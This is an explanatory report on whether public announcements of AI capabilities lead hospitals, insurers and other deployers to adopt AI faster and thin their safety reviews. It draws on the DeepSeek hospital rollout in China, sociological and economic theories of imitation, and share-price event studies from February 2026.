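# How Public Announcements of AI Capabilities Affect Safety Review in the Industries That Deploy AI

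## What is claimed when announcements are said to shorten safety review?

AI developers regularly announce new capabilities. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and other organisations then decide whether to use those systems and how thoroughly to check them first. One worry in AI governance is that the announcements make organisations feel they will lose out by waiting, so they adopt the systems sooner and review them less.

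The spread of DeepSeek through Chinese hospitals in early 2025 is one example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its R1 model publicly available on 20 January 2025 (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*), and anyone could download it and build on it for free. The Chinese government hailed DeepSeek's models as a success for Chinese innovation, and President Xi Jinping invited the company's founder to a symposium for entrepreneurs, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Caixin Global (2025) reported in *DeepSeek integration gives China’s health care stocks shot in the arm* that more than 30 health-care companies had added the models to their operations and that related share prices had surged.

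Hospitals adopted DeepSeek just as fast. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first deployment was on 10 February, three weeks after R1 came out. A month later, 33 of the hospitals had a total of 37 deployments, most commonly to help doctors reach a diagnosis. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals across China were using the models by early March, and that Chinese medical researchers had warned about the risk to patients.

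By the end of June, Jiang and colleagues had found 58 deployments at 48 of the top hospitals. The hospital mentioned a pre-launch assessment in 21 cases, gave results in 13, and named risks and what it was doing about them in 5. No hospital described its test data or method. One cause they name is competitive pressure, amplified by social media, on hospitals that feared looking technologically backward.

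This episode illustrates nearly the whole claim, but it provides little evidence about review. Jiang and colleagues counted what hospitals published, and they concede that a hospital may have tested the system without publishing anything about it. They still believe that most hospitals skipped a comprehensive assessment, because there was so little time for one. A hospital that put R1 into use by 10 March had at most seven weeks to examine it.

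### The five links

Taken apart, the claim has five links:

1. A developer announces a new capability.
2. Investors, boards or officials revise their expectations of what other organisations should be doing with AI.
3. An organisation decides to adopt the system, or to adopt it sooner than it had planned.
4. It shortens or thins its safety review.
5. Harm becomes more likely, because faults that a fuller review would have caught reach patients, customers or the public.

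Evidence for one link in the chain is not evidence for the next. Shares in several industries fell after AI developers' announcements in February 2026. The fall showed that investors had changed their expectations, but share prices don't show how anyone tests software. Links can also be skipped. For example, a hospital director may read the news and hurry without hearing from the board or the ministry.

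Revised expectations do not always push towards speed. DeepSeek's R1 led some Chinese officials to set an example by adopting it and others to tighten the rules. On 25 February 2025, while hospitals were rushing to adopt AI, health authorities in Hunan province banned online clinics from generating prescriptions with AI, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). Elsewhere in China, local governments were adopting DeepSeek for their own services within two months of R1's release, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

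In this report, a *developer* builds AI models, and a *deployer* uses someone else's model in its own products or operations. A *capability announcement* is a developer's public statement that its system can do something new, whether or not the developer releases the system. An *adoption announcement* is an organisation's public statement that it uses, or will use, an AI system. *Deployment pressure* is anything that makes a deployer expect to lose more by waiting, whether or not the system is ready.

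The hospital case involves both kinds of announcement. DeepSeek made a capability announcement in January, and each hospital that then posted about its new system made an adoption announcement. A hospital director deciding in March had seen dozens of adoption announcements, and may have been influenced more by a nearby hospital's than by anything DeepSeek said. DeepSeek also released the model with its announcement, so hospitals received a usable tool and a reason to hurry on the same day.

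### What a review contains, and how to cut it

*Safety review* means the checks a deployer makes before an AI system goes into use. At its centre is testing on cases like the deployer's own. Jiang and colleagues list seven things to test in a medical model:

- accuracy
- comprehensiveness, or whether an answer covers every aspect of the task
- factuality, or whether the answer rests on a source that someone can check
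- robustness to small disturbances such as typing errors
- fairness across groups of patients
- technical performance, such as response time
- uncertainty, or how unsure the model is of its own output

Besides the testing, the review includes a security assessment, a check on where personal data goes, a legal check, a plan for catching errors after launch, and a sign-off by someone with authority to refuse. WitnessAI's *How to shorten your AI approval cycle*, a vendor's guide, describes the process as passing through security, legal, compliance, risk and data-governance teams.

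A deployer can cut safety review in three ways. It can allow less time, giving reviewers ten days for work that used to take forty. It can run fewer tests. The Chinese hospitals that published results reported accuracy and, in one case, response time, but none of the other five qualities. Or it can weaken the reviewers' power to stop a launch, for instance by fixing the launch date before the review begins or by letting an executive overrule a refusal. A researcher who measured only the length of the review could miss this last change, because the review can take as long as before and include every test.

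A review with fewer tests may also have weaker ones. The hospitals reported that DeepSeek was right in 90% to 100% of diagnostic tasks, but published studies that compared its diagnoses with known answers found a range of 62.0% to 88.9%. Jiang and colleagues caution that the hospitals may have used cases chosen to fit their own workflows, and without the test data nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains.

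A review can be shortened without becoming worse. Some of the time in a slow review is spent waiting, for example for a committee that meets once a month. A deployer can also reuse tests from an earlier version of the same system, or use a quicker procedure for a tool that drafts meeting notes than for one that recommends drugs. Delay also harms people whom the system would have helped. A shorter review should be judged by whether it still finds the serious faults and whether anyone acts on them.

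A counterargument is that waiting has a value that even a thorough review cannot replace. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) summarise theoretical work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, in which gradual adoption is best when a new technology may do great damage. Later adopters can learn from the dangers that early ones reveal, which is impossible if everyone adopts at once. Jiang and colleagues found only two evaluations of DeepSeek in health care published before April 2025, the first on 28 February. However carefully the 33 early hospitals did their own checks, they had almost no results from elsewhere to go on.

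### Other reasons to deploy quickly

Safety review may go faster after an announcement because the new system is better, not because the announcement created pressure. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that DeepSeek matched established proprietary models on some medical tasks. A hospital that had rejected earlier models for poor performance would then have had good reason to change its mind.

The announced model may be cheaper to run. Lv and colleagues put the yearly cost of running a mid-sized version of R1 at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, against at least 2 million for the full model, which made the smaller version affordable for ordinary county hospitals. An open model may also be easier to review, because a hospital can run it on its own machines, as hospitals did in at least 37 of the 58 deployments. Patient records then need not leave the building, which legitimately simplifies part of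 the privacy check.

Vendors also push for AI adoption. One leading hospital built its model for kidney dialysis patients with Digital Health China Technologies, which is also listed among the affiliations of Lv and colleagues. National policy was already encouraging AI before R1 existed. In 2024, three Chinese health agencies published a guide to 84 uses of AI in health care.

Staff may already be using AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a Census Bureau survey of American businesses and found workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of those workers used AI that their firm had not formally adopted. A manager who discovers this may hurry to approve an official tool to bring the practice under control, and that quick approval could make the firm safer.

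### What would show causation

To separate pressure from these other causes, a researcher would need records of when each review started and ended, which tests the reviewers ran, whether they sent the system back, and what went wrong after launch. The researcher would compare the records from before and after an announcement, both in firms whose business it concerns ("exposed" firms) and in other firms. The comparison needs the other firms because reviews may be getting shorter everywhere, for instance as testing tools improve.

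Suppose a developer announces that its system can settle motor-insurance claims. Researchers collect records for the six months before and after the announcement from insurers, which are exposed to it, and from freight companies, which are not. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Insurers before | Insurers after | Freight before | Freight after | Difference between the two changes |
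|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of review, days | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45 | −15 |
| Tests per system | 30 | 24 | 28 | 28 | −6 |
| Proposals refused or sent back | 20% | 12% | 18% | 17% | −7 points |
| Serious faults per 100 launches | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | +2 |

The insurers cut their reviews by 20 days and the freight companies cut theirs by 5, so the estimated effect of the announcement is (40 − 60) − (45 − 50) = −15 days. The insurers also ran fewer tests and refused less often, and their serious faults rose by two more per 100 launches than those in freight. If faults had risen equally in both groups, there would have been no visible loss of safety from the shorter reviews, and the last part of the claim, that shorter reviews lead to more serious faults, would have failed.

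The calculation assumes that reviews in both industries would have changed by the same amount without the announcement. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether reviews in the two industries changed by similar amounts in earlier months. They also have to check whether firms' submissions changed, since insurers might start proposing simpler uses that need a shorter review.

The hospital case is harder to interpret because a better or cheaper product arrives together with the news, and the product itself could explain a shorter review. Researchers can address this by studying announcements that come without a release, or by looking at reviews of unrelated AI systems that were already under way at the exposed firms. If the insurers suddenly rush the review of a recruitment tool they have been considering since spring, the merits of a new claims system cannot explain the change.

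Nobody has the records needed to test whether announcements shortened safety review at the Chinese hospitals. Jiang and colleagues had deployment dates and public posts, but no review times from before the announcements and no comparison group of hospitals that the news had not reached. Surveys in which managers say they feel pressure do not show what the managers then did.

### How much AI organisations actually use

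Claims of a rush also need a baseline, and the best known one for the United States is a Census Bureau survey of businesses. In its latest reading, 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share using AI had hovered between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Readings from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau broadened the question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. The survey's response rate is low, around 10% in the months that Bonney and colleagues studied.

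The same survey records firms' plans to use AI as well as their actual use, so it offers a rough test of whether they are rushing. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. By the first half of 2025, adoption was in line with plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). It is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. This shift is equally consistent with pressure to deploy and with products improving more than managers expected.

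AI adoption appears higher when measured by individuals than by firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of individuals who used generative AI for work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of individuals had reached 45.2% by May 2026, though generative AI took up only 6.3% of working hours. Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% of employees use AI daily and 53% use it at least a few times a year. In its *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 49% say their organisation has introduced AI tools, but only 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for them.

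Company records suggest that deep use is rarer. Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the annual filings of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The model rated 11% of the companies as having AI deeply embedded in the business in 2025 and another 10% as using it in production, while 18% did not mention adopting it. Two-thirds of the companies in the top two grades were technology firms.

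*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. OpenAI employs or pays all five authors. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from firms that were already customers. Adoption rates don't capture growth among existing customers, and a safety review done at purchase may miss it too. If a hospital approves a model for drafting letters and its doctors later start asking it for diagnoses, the hospital still counts as one adopter.

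## Why do organisations copy one another when they cannot judge a technology?

A hospital director who reads that a new model can diagnose patients cannot easily tell whether it would do so in her own hospital, because finding out takes test cases, specialists and time. She can see much sooner what other hospitals are doing, and there are two main explanations of why she might copy them. Sociologists suggest she does it for legitimacy, because an organisation that behaves as others expect keeps the trust of its funders, regulators and staff. Economists suggest she does it for information, because another hospital's decision is a clue to what that hospital knows. Both explanations are mainly about the third link of the chain, the decision to adopt, but the sociological one also leads to a prediction about safety review.

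### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave the best-known sociological account of why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or banks, grow more alike as their managers try to change them. They called this tendency *institutional isomorphism* and attributed it to three pressures.

*Coercive pressure* comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government, a parent company or a dominant customer. DiMaggio and Powell expected it to be strongest where an organisation depends heavily on one source of money or permission. After a capability announcement, a health ministry might ask public hospitals for their AI plans, or a carmaker might tell its suppliers to use AI and lower their prices. The developer has no such power over the deployer, so an announcement leads to coercive pressure only if someone with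 that power acts on it.

*Mimetic pressure* is the pull to copy others under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that it would be strongest where managers don't understand how a technology produces its results, or where the organisation's own goals are vague. Managers then model their organisation on others they think are successful. An announcement can add to this uncertainty, because a bank's managers learn that something has changed without learning what it means for banks. If a respected competitor then adopts the system, they can copy its decision.

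*Normative pressure* comes from the professions. People who trained at the same schools and belong to the same associations share an idea of good practice, which they take with them when they change employers. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be stronger where organisations hire managers for their academic credentials and where those managers are active in professional associations. A radiologist who hears at a conference that good departments now use AI to read scans may ask their own department to do the same. This pressure probably acts more slowly than a letter from a ministry, since curricula and clinical guidelines take years to change.

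The pressures can point in different directions. During the DeepSeek rush in China, the government's praise favoured speed, while some medical researchers favoured caution.

The prediction that uncertainty leads organisations to copy one another has had mixed results. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* tested it on the choice of investment bank as adviser in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A buyer could copy the most common choice, what certain kinds of firm chose, or a choice that had turned out well for others. Uncertainty increased the first kind of copying and partly increased the second, but did not increase the third. If hospitals choose AI systems the way these buyers chose banks, uncertainty will make them more likely to adopt widely used systems, but no more likely to consider how well those systems have performed elsewhere.

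Some kinds of uncertainty reduce copying. *Decomposing Uncertainty and Its Effects on Imitation in Firm Exit Decisions* used 29 years of data on the exits of private venture capital firms and found that firms learned from one another's exits, but that certain types of uncertainty weakened this effect. The difficulty of judging AI therefore does not by itself mean that firms will copy each other.

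### What a firm gains by following a fashion

Organisations may also benefit from copying one another even when the technology itself brings no benefit. The organisation theorist Eric Abrahamson developed a theory of *management fashion*, which Baskerville and Myers (2009) applied to information systems. A management fashion is a fairly short-lived belief that a certain technique is at the forefront of rational management. In Abrahamson's account, managers need to look rational and up to date, and consultants, business schools and the business press compete to supply techniques that help them do so. A capability announcement gives these suppliers something new to promote. It can also make a hospital's existing procedure look old-fashioned even though the procedure works as well as before.

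*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010), a shorter account of the study *Chasing the Hottest IT*, measured what large firms gained by following such fashions. Wang studied eight technologies that had been in fashion, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management. His sample was 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 that had appeared in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies and reported their technology budgets in an annual survey. For each company, he recorded how often its name appeared in articles about a technology whose popularity was rising, and how much it had budgeted for these technologies. He then compared both measures with the company's reputation, chief executive pay and financial performance in the following years.

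| | Reputation, next year | Chief executive's pay, next year | Company performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name appears 1% more often with a fashionable technology | 0.52% higher | About 0.27% higher | No difference |
| Company invests another $1 million in fashionable technology | 0.66 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10 | About $45,000 higher | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

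Companies gained reputation when the press linked them to a fashionable technology, even if they had not invested in it. Chief executives earned more after their companies invested, regardless of how the companies performed. Technologies past their peak in the press brought no gain in reputation. The risk of missing that gain by waiting is one source of pressure to deploy.

Wang did not assign fashionable technologies to companies at random, and ambitious companies may both buy new technology and become more admired for other reasons. Using the following year's reputation does not remove that problem. The investment figure also cannot hold for large sums, because $15 million would then add 9.9 points on a scale that spans only nine points, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size.

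Following the fashion was not a mistake for these companies in the long run, since most of the eight technologies became a normal part of their work. By contrast, many companies abandoned fashionable management techniques such as quality circles once the fashion ended. A manager who adopts AI early might therefore improve both her reputation and, after a costly year or two, her company's results. Wang did not measure how carefully the companies tested what they bought, or whether anyone came to harm.

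In another paper, Wang argued that widespread public discussion of a technology itself raises adoption. If that is right, developers' announcements can encourage adoption simply by keeping AI in the news.

### When ignoring your own test is rational

Hospitals might copy one another even if they cared only about whether the system works. An *informational cascade* begins when a decision-maker does best to follow earlier decision-makers, regardless of her own information. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used this idea to explain why groups converge on one behaviour and why that behaviour can suddenly change.

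Suppose an AI system is either ready for hospitals or not, and the two are equally likely at the start. Hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each runs a small private trial that gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and sees what earlier hospitals decided but not what their trials showed. A hospital adopts the system if, judging by this evidence, the system is more likely than not to be ready. If the evidence is exactly balanced, the hospital follows its own trial.

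If favourable trials outnumber unfavourable ones by *k*, the probability that the system is ready is 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ). This is 70% when *k* is 1 and about 84% when *k* is 2.

| Hospital | What it has seen | Its own trial | Probability that the system is ready | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Favourable | 70% | Adopts |
| B | A adopted | Favourable | 84% | Adopts |
| B, had its trial gone badly | A adopted | Unfavourable | 50% | Follows its own trial and refuses |
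| C | A and B adopted | Unfavourable | 70% | Adopts anyway |

Hospital C can work out that A and B both had favourable trials. Even if its own trial is unfavourable, two of the three results favour the system, so the probability that the system is ready is (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is again 70%. C therefore adopts whatever its trial shows. Hospital D knows this, so it learns nothing from C's decision and is in the same position as C was. The same is true of every later hospital, so a hundred adoptions would be based on the results of just two small trials.

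Both trials may have been wrong. If the system is not ready, A and B both get favourable results with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both get unfavourable ones with probability 0.49. If their results differ, they cancel out and the next pair decides. The chance that the hospitals adopt a system that is not ready is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that in the original model a hospital with balanced evidence tosses a coin. The cascade still starts with C under that rule, but the chance that it is wrong rises to about 25%. If 33 hospitals instead shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

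Hospital C also has no reason to run its trial, since the result cannot change its decision. A perfectly rational hospital would save the money, which is the closest the model comes to the fourth link, the thinning of review. But a safety review is not only for deciding whether to buy. Hospital C still needs to find out whether the system works with its own records and patients, and A's decision is little help with that.

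### What a shared announcement adds

In the example, the hospitals learn only from their own trials and from each other. An announcement reaches all of them at once. Suppose that, before A decides, the developer announces that the system is ready, and the hospitals know that such announcements are right 70% of the time. The announcement then counts as one more favourable trial. If A adopts, B will adopt too, even after an unfavourable trial, so the cascade begins one hospital earlier.

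When such an announcement is wrong, the chance that the hospitals end up adopting an unready system rises from 16% to 41%. When it is right, the chance that they end up refusing a ready system falls from 16% to 5%. If hospitals trust the announcement more than their own trials, even hospital A ignores its trial, and no hospital's testing affects any decision.

All this assumes that the announcement carries information. If a developer would announce success whether or not its system was ready, the announcement tells hospitals nothing, and a rational director would ignore it. She might still feel pressure, because she knows that her board, her patients and the hospital across town have heard the same news and may be less sceptical. The sociological account explains this pressure, which the economic one leaves out.

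A shared announcement also makes copying harder to detect. If 30 hospitals adopt a system in the same month, they may have copied one another, or each may have read the same news and decided independently. The adoption dates would look much the same in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare hospitals that learn of others' decisions with similar hospitals that do not, as in the field experiments in which researchers tell firms about their rivals' use of AI.

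A little new public information can break a cascade, even when behaviour looked settled. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing a single signal, no better than one individual's private information, could make the next decision-maker rely on her own signal again. Suppose that after A and B have adopted, someone publishes one unfavourable trial. The favourable lead falls from two to one, so C's own trial matters again.

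This can happen only if someone publishes a result as well as a decision. The Chinese hospitals that adopted DeepSeek seldom published results, so other hospitals mostly saw decisions, roughly as in the model.

Unlike the deployers in the model, real ones have different needs and tests of varying strength. A cancer centre and a village clinic need different things from a system, so adoption by one is weak evidence that the system would suit the other. *How fragile are information cascades?* notes that wrong cascades do not form if there is no limit to how informative a private signal can be, because someone eventually gets a result strong enough to outweigh the evidence from earlier choices. A few deployers with thorough tests might therefore protect the rest, if they act on their results and others can see them do so.

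### Recent tests with firms and with simulated firms

Researchers usually measure institutional pressure by asking managers about it. For *How External Institutional Forces Shape Digital Transformation* (2026), Wang, Keoy and Khan handed out 320 questionnaires in China and analysed 286 of them. About three-quarters of the respondents were middle or senior managers and the rest were junior supervisors. Respondents used five-point scales to rate statements about coercive, normative and mimetic pressure and about their firm's digital transformation and performance.

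Mimetic pressure had the strongest relationship with digital transformation, with a coefficient of 0.362, compared with 0.193 for normative pressure and 0.142 for coercive pressure. Among firms reporting the same coercive and normative pressure, those scoring one standard deviation higher on mimetic pressure tended to score about a third of a standard deviation higher on digital transformation. The gap between the normative and coercive coefficients is smaller than the standard error of either, so their order could easily be due to chance.

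The result fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory, but it is about digital technology in general. Wang and colleagues did not measure AI adoption separately or ask about safety review. They also deliberately gave priority to firms that were sensitive to outside pressure and had begun or were promoting a digital transformation, so their sample cannot show how common the pressure is among Chinese firms.

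A survey taken at one moment also cannot show that pressure caused adoption. Adoption may instead have caused the reported pressure, because a manager who has just bought a new system may start to notice which competitors have one, or may justify the purchase by saying the market left no choice. Something else may also cause both. For example, a large firm in a fast-changing industry faces more competition and has more money for technology. Since the same person rates the pressure and the transformation on the same form, someone who tends to give high marks will make the two look related even if they are not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish the direction of cause and call for studies that follow firms over time.

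The evidence on AI itself is thinner. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, cite research in which organisations were more likely to invest in AI when they felt pressure to satisfy customers and become more competitive. They argue that AI tools themselves make organisations more alike, because a tool that learns from all its users recommends what suits the average one. Their example is an email program that offers everyone the same opening phrase, so that people who accept it begin to write alike. Two banks could therefore end up with similar procedures because they bought similar tools, even if neither looked at the other, so similarity after adoption is poor evidence of copying.

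*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a language model makes the decisions of 300 firms. In the simulation, insurance against AI failures increased adoption from 75% of firms to 84%. Firms also rated adoption more highly when more of their neighbours had adopted, though the coefficients were small (0.013, 0.017 and 0.027 in three runs).

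The simulation illustrates how peer influence might work, but it is not evidence about real firms. Yuan and colleagues designed it with cascade pressure in mind and gave each firm a sensitivity to its peers, so a positive effect mainly shows that the program worked as they intended. The simulated firms chose whether to use AI and whether to insure it, but they had no safety review to shorten.

### A review that exists only on paper

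The theory so far has been about adoption, but the prediction about safety review comes from an older paper, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often set up departments and procedures because society expects them, not because the work requires them. These expectations often conflict with getting the work done. One of their examples is a safety inspector who causes intolerable delay.

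An organisation can escape this conflict by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal procedure for outsiders to see while its staff do what they find practical. According to Meyer and Rowan, such organisations stop collecting information that might embarrass them, and inspection becomes a ceremony. They wrote that hospitals, for example, try to ignore data on how many patients they cure. Instead of checking, managers and outsiders trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

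Decoupled AI review might occur at a hospital where a committee must approve every AI system, but the director has already told the press that a new one will go live in March. The committee meets in February, reads the vendor's own test results, completes the checklist and signs. An auditor who checked the policy, the minutes and the signature would find nothing missing, although the committee had no real chance of refusing.

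George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue that decision-makers separate symbolic from substantive action when they cannot tell whether a change in their environment is an opportunity or a threat. A hospital unsure what an announcement means for it could announce an AI programme to satisfy its board while changing very little on the wards. The adoption itself would be largely symbolic, and a superficial review would put patients at little risk because hardly anyone would be using the system.

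Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. By the same reasoning, a review of an AI system that reads number plates should be harder to fake than a review of one that advises on treatment. Anyone can check a number plate, but a patient may recover or die for many reasons besides the advice.

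Meyer and Rowan did not regard all this as fraud. Staff who believe in their organisation often make things work informally, out of sight and sometimes against the rules. A hospital with a superficial official review may have doctors who check every recommendation, and a researcher who read only the paperwork would underestimate the hospital's safety. The 1977 paper uses examples, mostly schools and hospitals, to explain how reviews could become empty, but it does not test that explanation or show how often this happens.

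### The same pressures can spread safety review

Under the theory of isomorphism, organisations copy caution as well as speed. Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations added safety programmes and hired safety professionals as safety and pollution became concerns of law, unions and public opinion. Safety review of AI could spread in the same way.

Coercive pressure can speed up or restrict the use of AI, depending on what those in power demand. A military command can order its units to deploy new models quickly, but a regulator can forbid a use of AI, as Hunan's health authorities did with online prescriptions. Normative pressure may well encourage review, since doctors, engineers and auditors learn to test things before relying on them. Mimetic pressure could also encourage review if a respected hospital published its test protocol and others adopted it because they were unsure how to examine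 a language model.

Cascades can also lead organisations to refuse a technology. In the example with trials that are right 70% of the time, two early refusals would lead every later hospital to refuse, even after a favourable trial of its own. A stricter standard makes this more likely. If each hospital demanded 90% confidence before adopting, A would refuse even after a favourable trial, which would leave it only 70% confident. Because A would refuse whatever its trial showed, B would learn nothing from the refusal and would also refuse. No hospital would adopt the system, however good it was, until someone produced better evidence.

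*AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use* (Pervez, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside pressures affect professionals' use of generative AI partly through their employer's own rules. These rules include transparency, ethical safeguards and monitoring of use, and they can strengthen or weaken the effect of those pressures. The paper presents no data, but its framework suggests that pressure to adopt AI may also lead an organisation to set up rules that restrain its use.

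This counter-argument shows that isomorphism alone does not predict less safety. Whether organisations copy adoption or careful review depends on which one the powerful demand, which one professionals respect and which one others can see. Adoption is easier to see. A hospital can announce a new AI system in one post, and the companies in Wang's study gained reputation from press mentions alone. Hardly anyone outside the hospital can see how many cases it tested or whether its committee was free to reject the system. Organisations can copy only what they can observe, so adoption may spread faster than careful review.

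Decoupling adds a further difficulty, because organisations may adopt the form of a review without its substance. If regulators require every hospital to have an AI committee, every hospital will probably have one, and some committees will approve whatever they receive. Counting committees or written policies would then make review look stronger while its quality stayed the same or fell. To assess quality, a researcher would have to check how often committees refused a system, and whether they still did so after a rival hospital had announced that it was using the same one.

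## Do announcements by AI developers move share prices in other industries?

Announcements by AI developers have moved share prices in other industries on particular days, sometimes by more than 10%. The average movement across many announcements is much smaller, and whether it is statistically significant depends on how researchers adjust for other events at the time. Share prices are useful evidence on the second link of the chain, in which investors revise their expectations, because price movements are easy to date and a company's board can notice a fall without understanding the new AI system.

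### How an event study works

An *event study* compares a share's return around a dated event with the return that researchers would have expected without the event. The difference is the *abnormal return*. The expected return usually comes from a market model:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the share's actual return on the day and Rₘ is the whole market's return. The share's usual return on a day when the market does not move is α, and β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) used the period from roughly the 120th to the 20th trading day before each event.

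On 3 February 2026, for example, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 16%, while the S&P 500 index fell 0.84%. If α is zero and β is 1, the model predicts a return of −0.84%, and the abnormal return is −16 − (−0.84) = −15.16%. If β were 1.5, the model would predict −1.26%, and the abnormal return would be −14.74%. The choice of β hardly matters for a fall this large, but it matters much more in a study of many announcements, where the average effect may be below 1%.

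Investors may hear of an event early or take days to react, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, called the *event window*. The sum is the *cumulative abnormal return*. The window [−1, +1] runs from the trading day before the event to the trading day after it. Dividing the average return by its standard error gives a *t-statistic*. If the event had no effect, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 would occur about 5% of the time.

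A significant result means that the shares moved unusually around the event, but something other than the event may have moved them. If a company publishes bad results on the day a developer releases a model, the formula cannot separate their effects.

### The falls of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The legal plug-in helps in-house lawyers with routine work such as reviewing contracts.

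Shares in legal-information companies plunged the following Tuesday, 3 February. Thomson Reuters fell 16%, Britain's RELX 14% and the Netherlands' Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* (2026). These are the best figures for the full day. Other reports differ, mostly because journalists wrote them while the shares were still trading. Sharecast News (2026) reported RELX down 11% and Wolters Kluwer down 8.8% at 12:30 London time. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reported Thomson Reuters down more than 17% shortly before noon in New York, and Reuters reported a fall of nearly 18% during the session.

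The selling spread well beyond legal publishing. Reuters reported that shares fell 19.7% at the online legal services company LegalZoom, 11.2% at the advertising group Omnicom and 10.5% at the financial data company FactSet.

Reports also disagree about a widely repeated total of $285 billion in lost market value. The Law Gazette says legal technology companies lost that amount over five trading days, while AllMind AI's *Explained* says software, legal technology and financial-services companies lost it in a single day. A loss that large is more plausible for the wider group, but the percentage falls in individual companies' share prices are firmer evidence than either version.

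Morningstar's analysts thought investors had overreacted. They pointed out that the plug-in does not do legal research, which is the core of Thomson Reuters' and RELX's legal businesses, and they left their valuations of all three companies unchanged. They also put legal work at 45% of operating profit for Thomson Reuters but only 10% to 13% for RELX and Wolters Kluwer. If investors valued every pound of RELX's profit equally, losing its entire legal business would have cut its value by 10% to 13%, but its shares fell by 14%. Investors must therefore have been worried about more than the legal plug-in, or selling for other reasons.

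On Monday 23 February, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its programming tool, Claude Code, could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language. Banks, insurers and governments still run COBOL software on IBM's mainframe computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest daily fall since October 2000, Thomas (2026) reported for Reuters in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*.

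The shares soon recovered some of their losses. IBM rose 2.7% on 24 February after the bank UBS raised its rating of the shares, according to Stocktwits' *As IBM Stock Rebounds From Historic Selloff, Analysts Downplay Anthropic AI Threat* (2026). A share that falls from $100 to $86.80 and then gains 2.7% is worth about $89.14, so IBM had regained less than a fifth of its loss. Thomson Reuters rose nearly 12% the same day, according to the news digest *anthropic launches nvidia while amazon expands its platform* (2026).

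Software shares rallied in late summer, then slumped again, according to The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers*. A price reaction that partly reverses within days may have been a mistake, but the continuing swings suggest that investors are still unsure how much AI will hurt these companies.

### Other news on the same days

Legal-information shares had been falling long before the plug-ins came out. RELX's share price had almost halved since its peak in February 2025, and Thomson Reuters' had fallen about 22% during 2025, according to Reuters. Marchese reported that National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from 300 to 190 Canadian dollars earlier in the week of the sell-off. Investors who were already nervous may have reacted more strongly to the plug-ins than they would have a year earlier.

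Shares in the advertising group Publicis fell by over 9% on 3 February, but the company had also published its results that day. Including it among the companies whose shares fell because of Anthropic's plug-ins would count investors' reaction to the results as a reaction to Anthropic.

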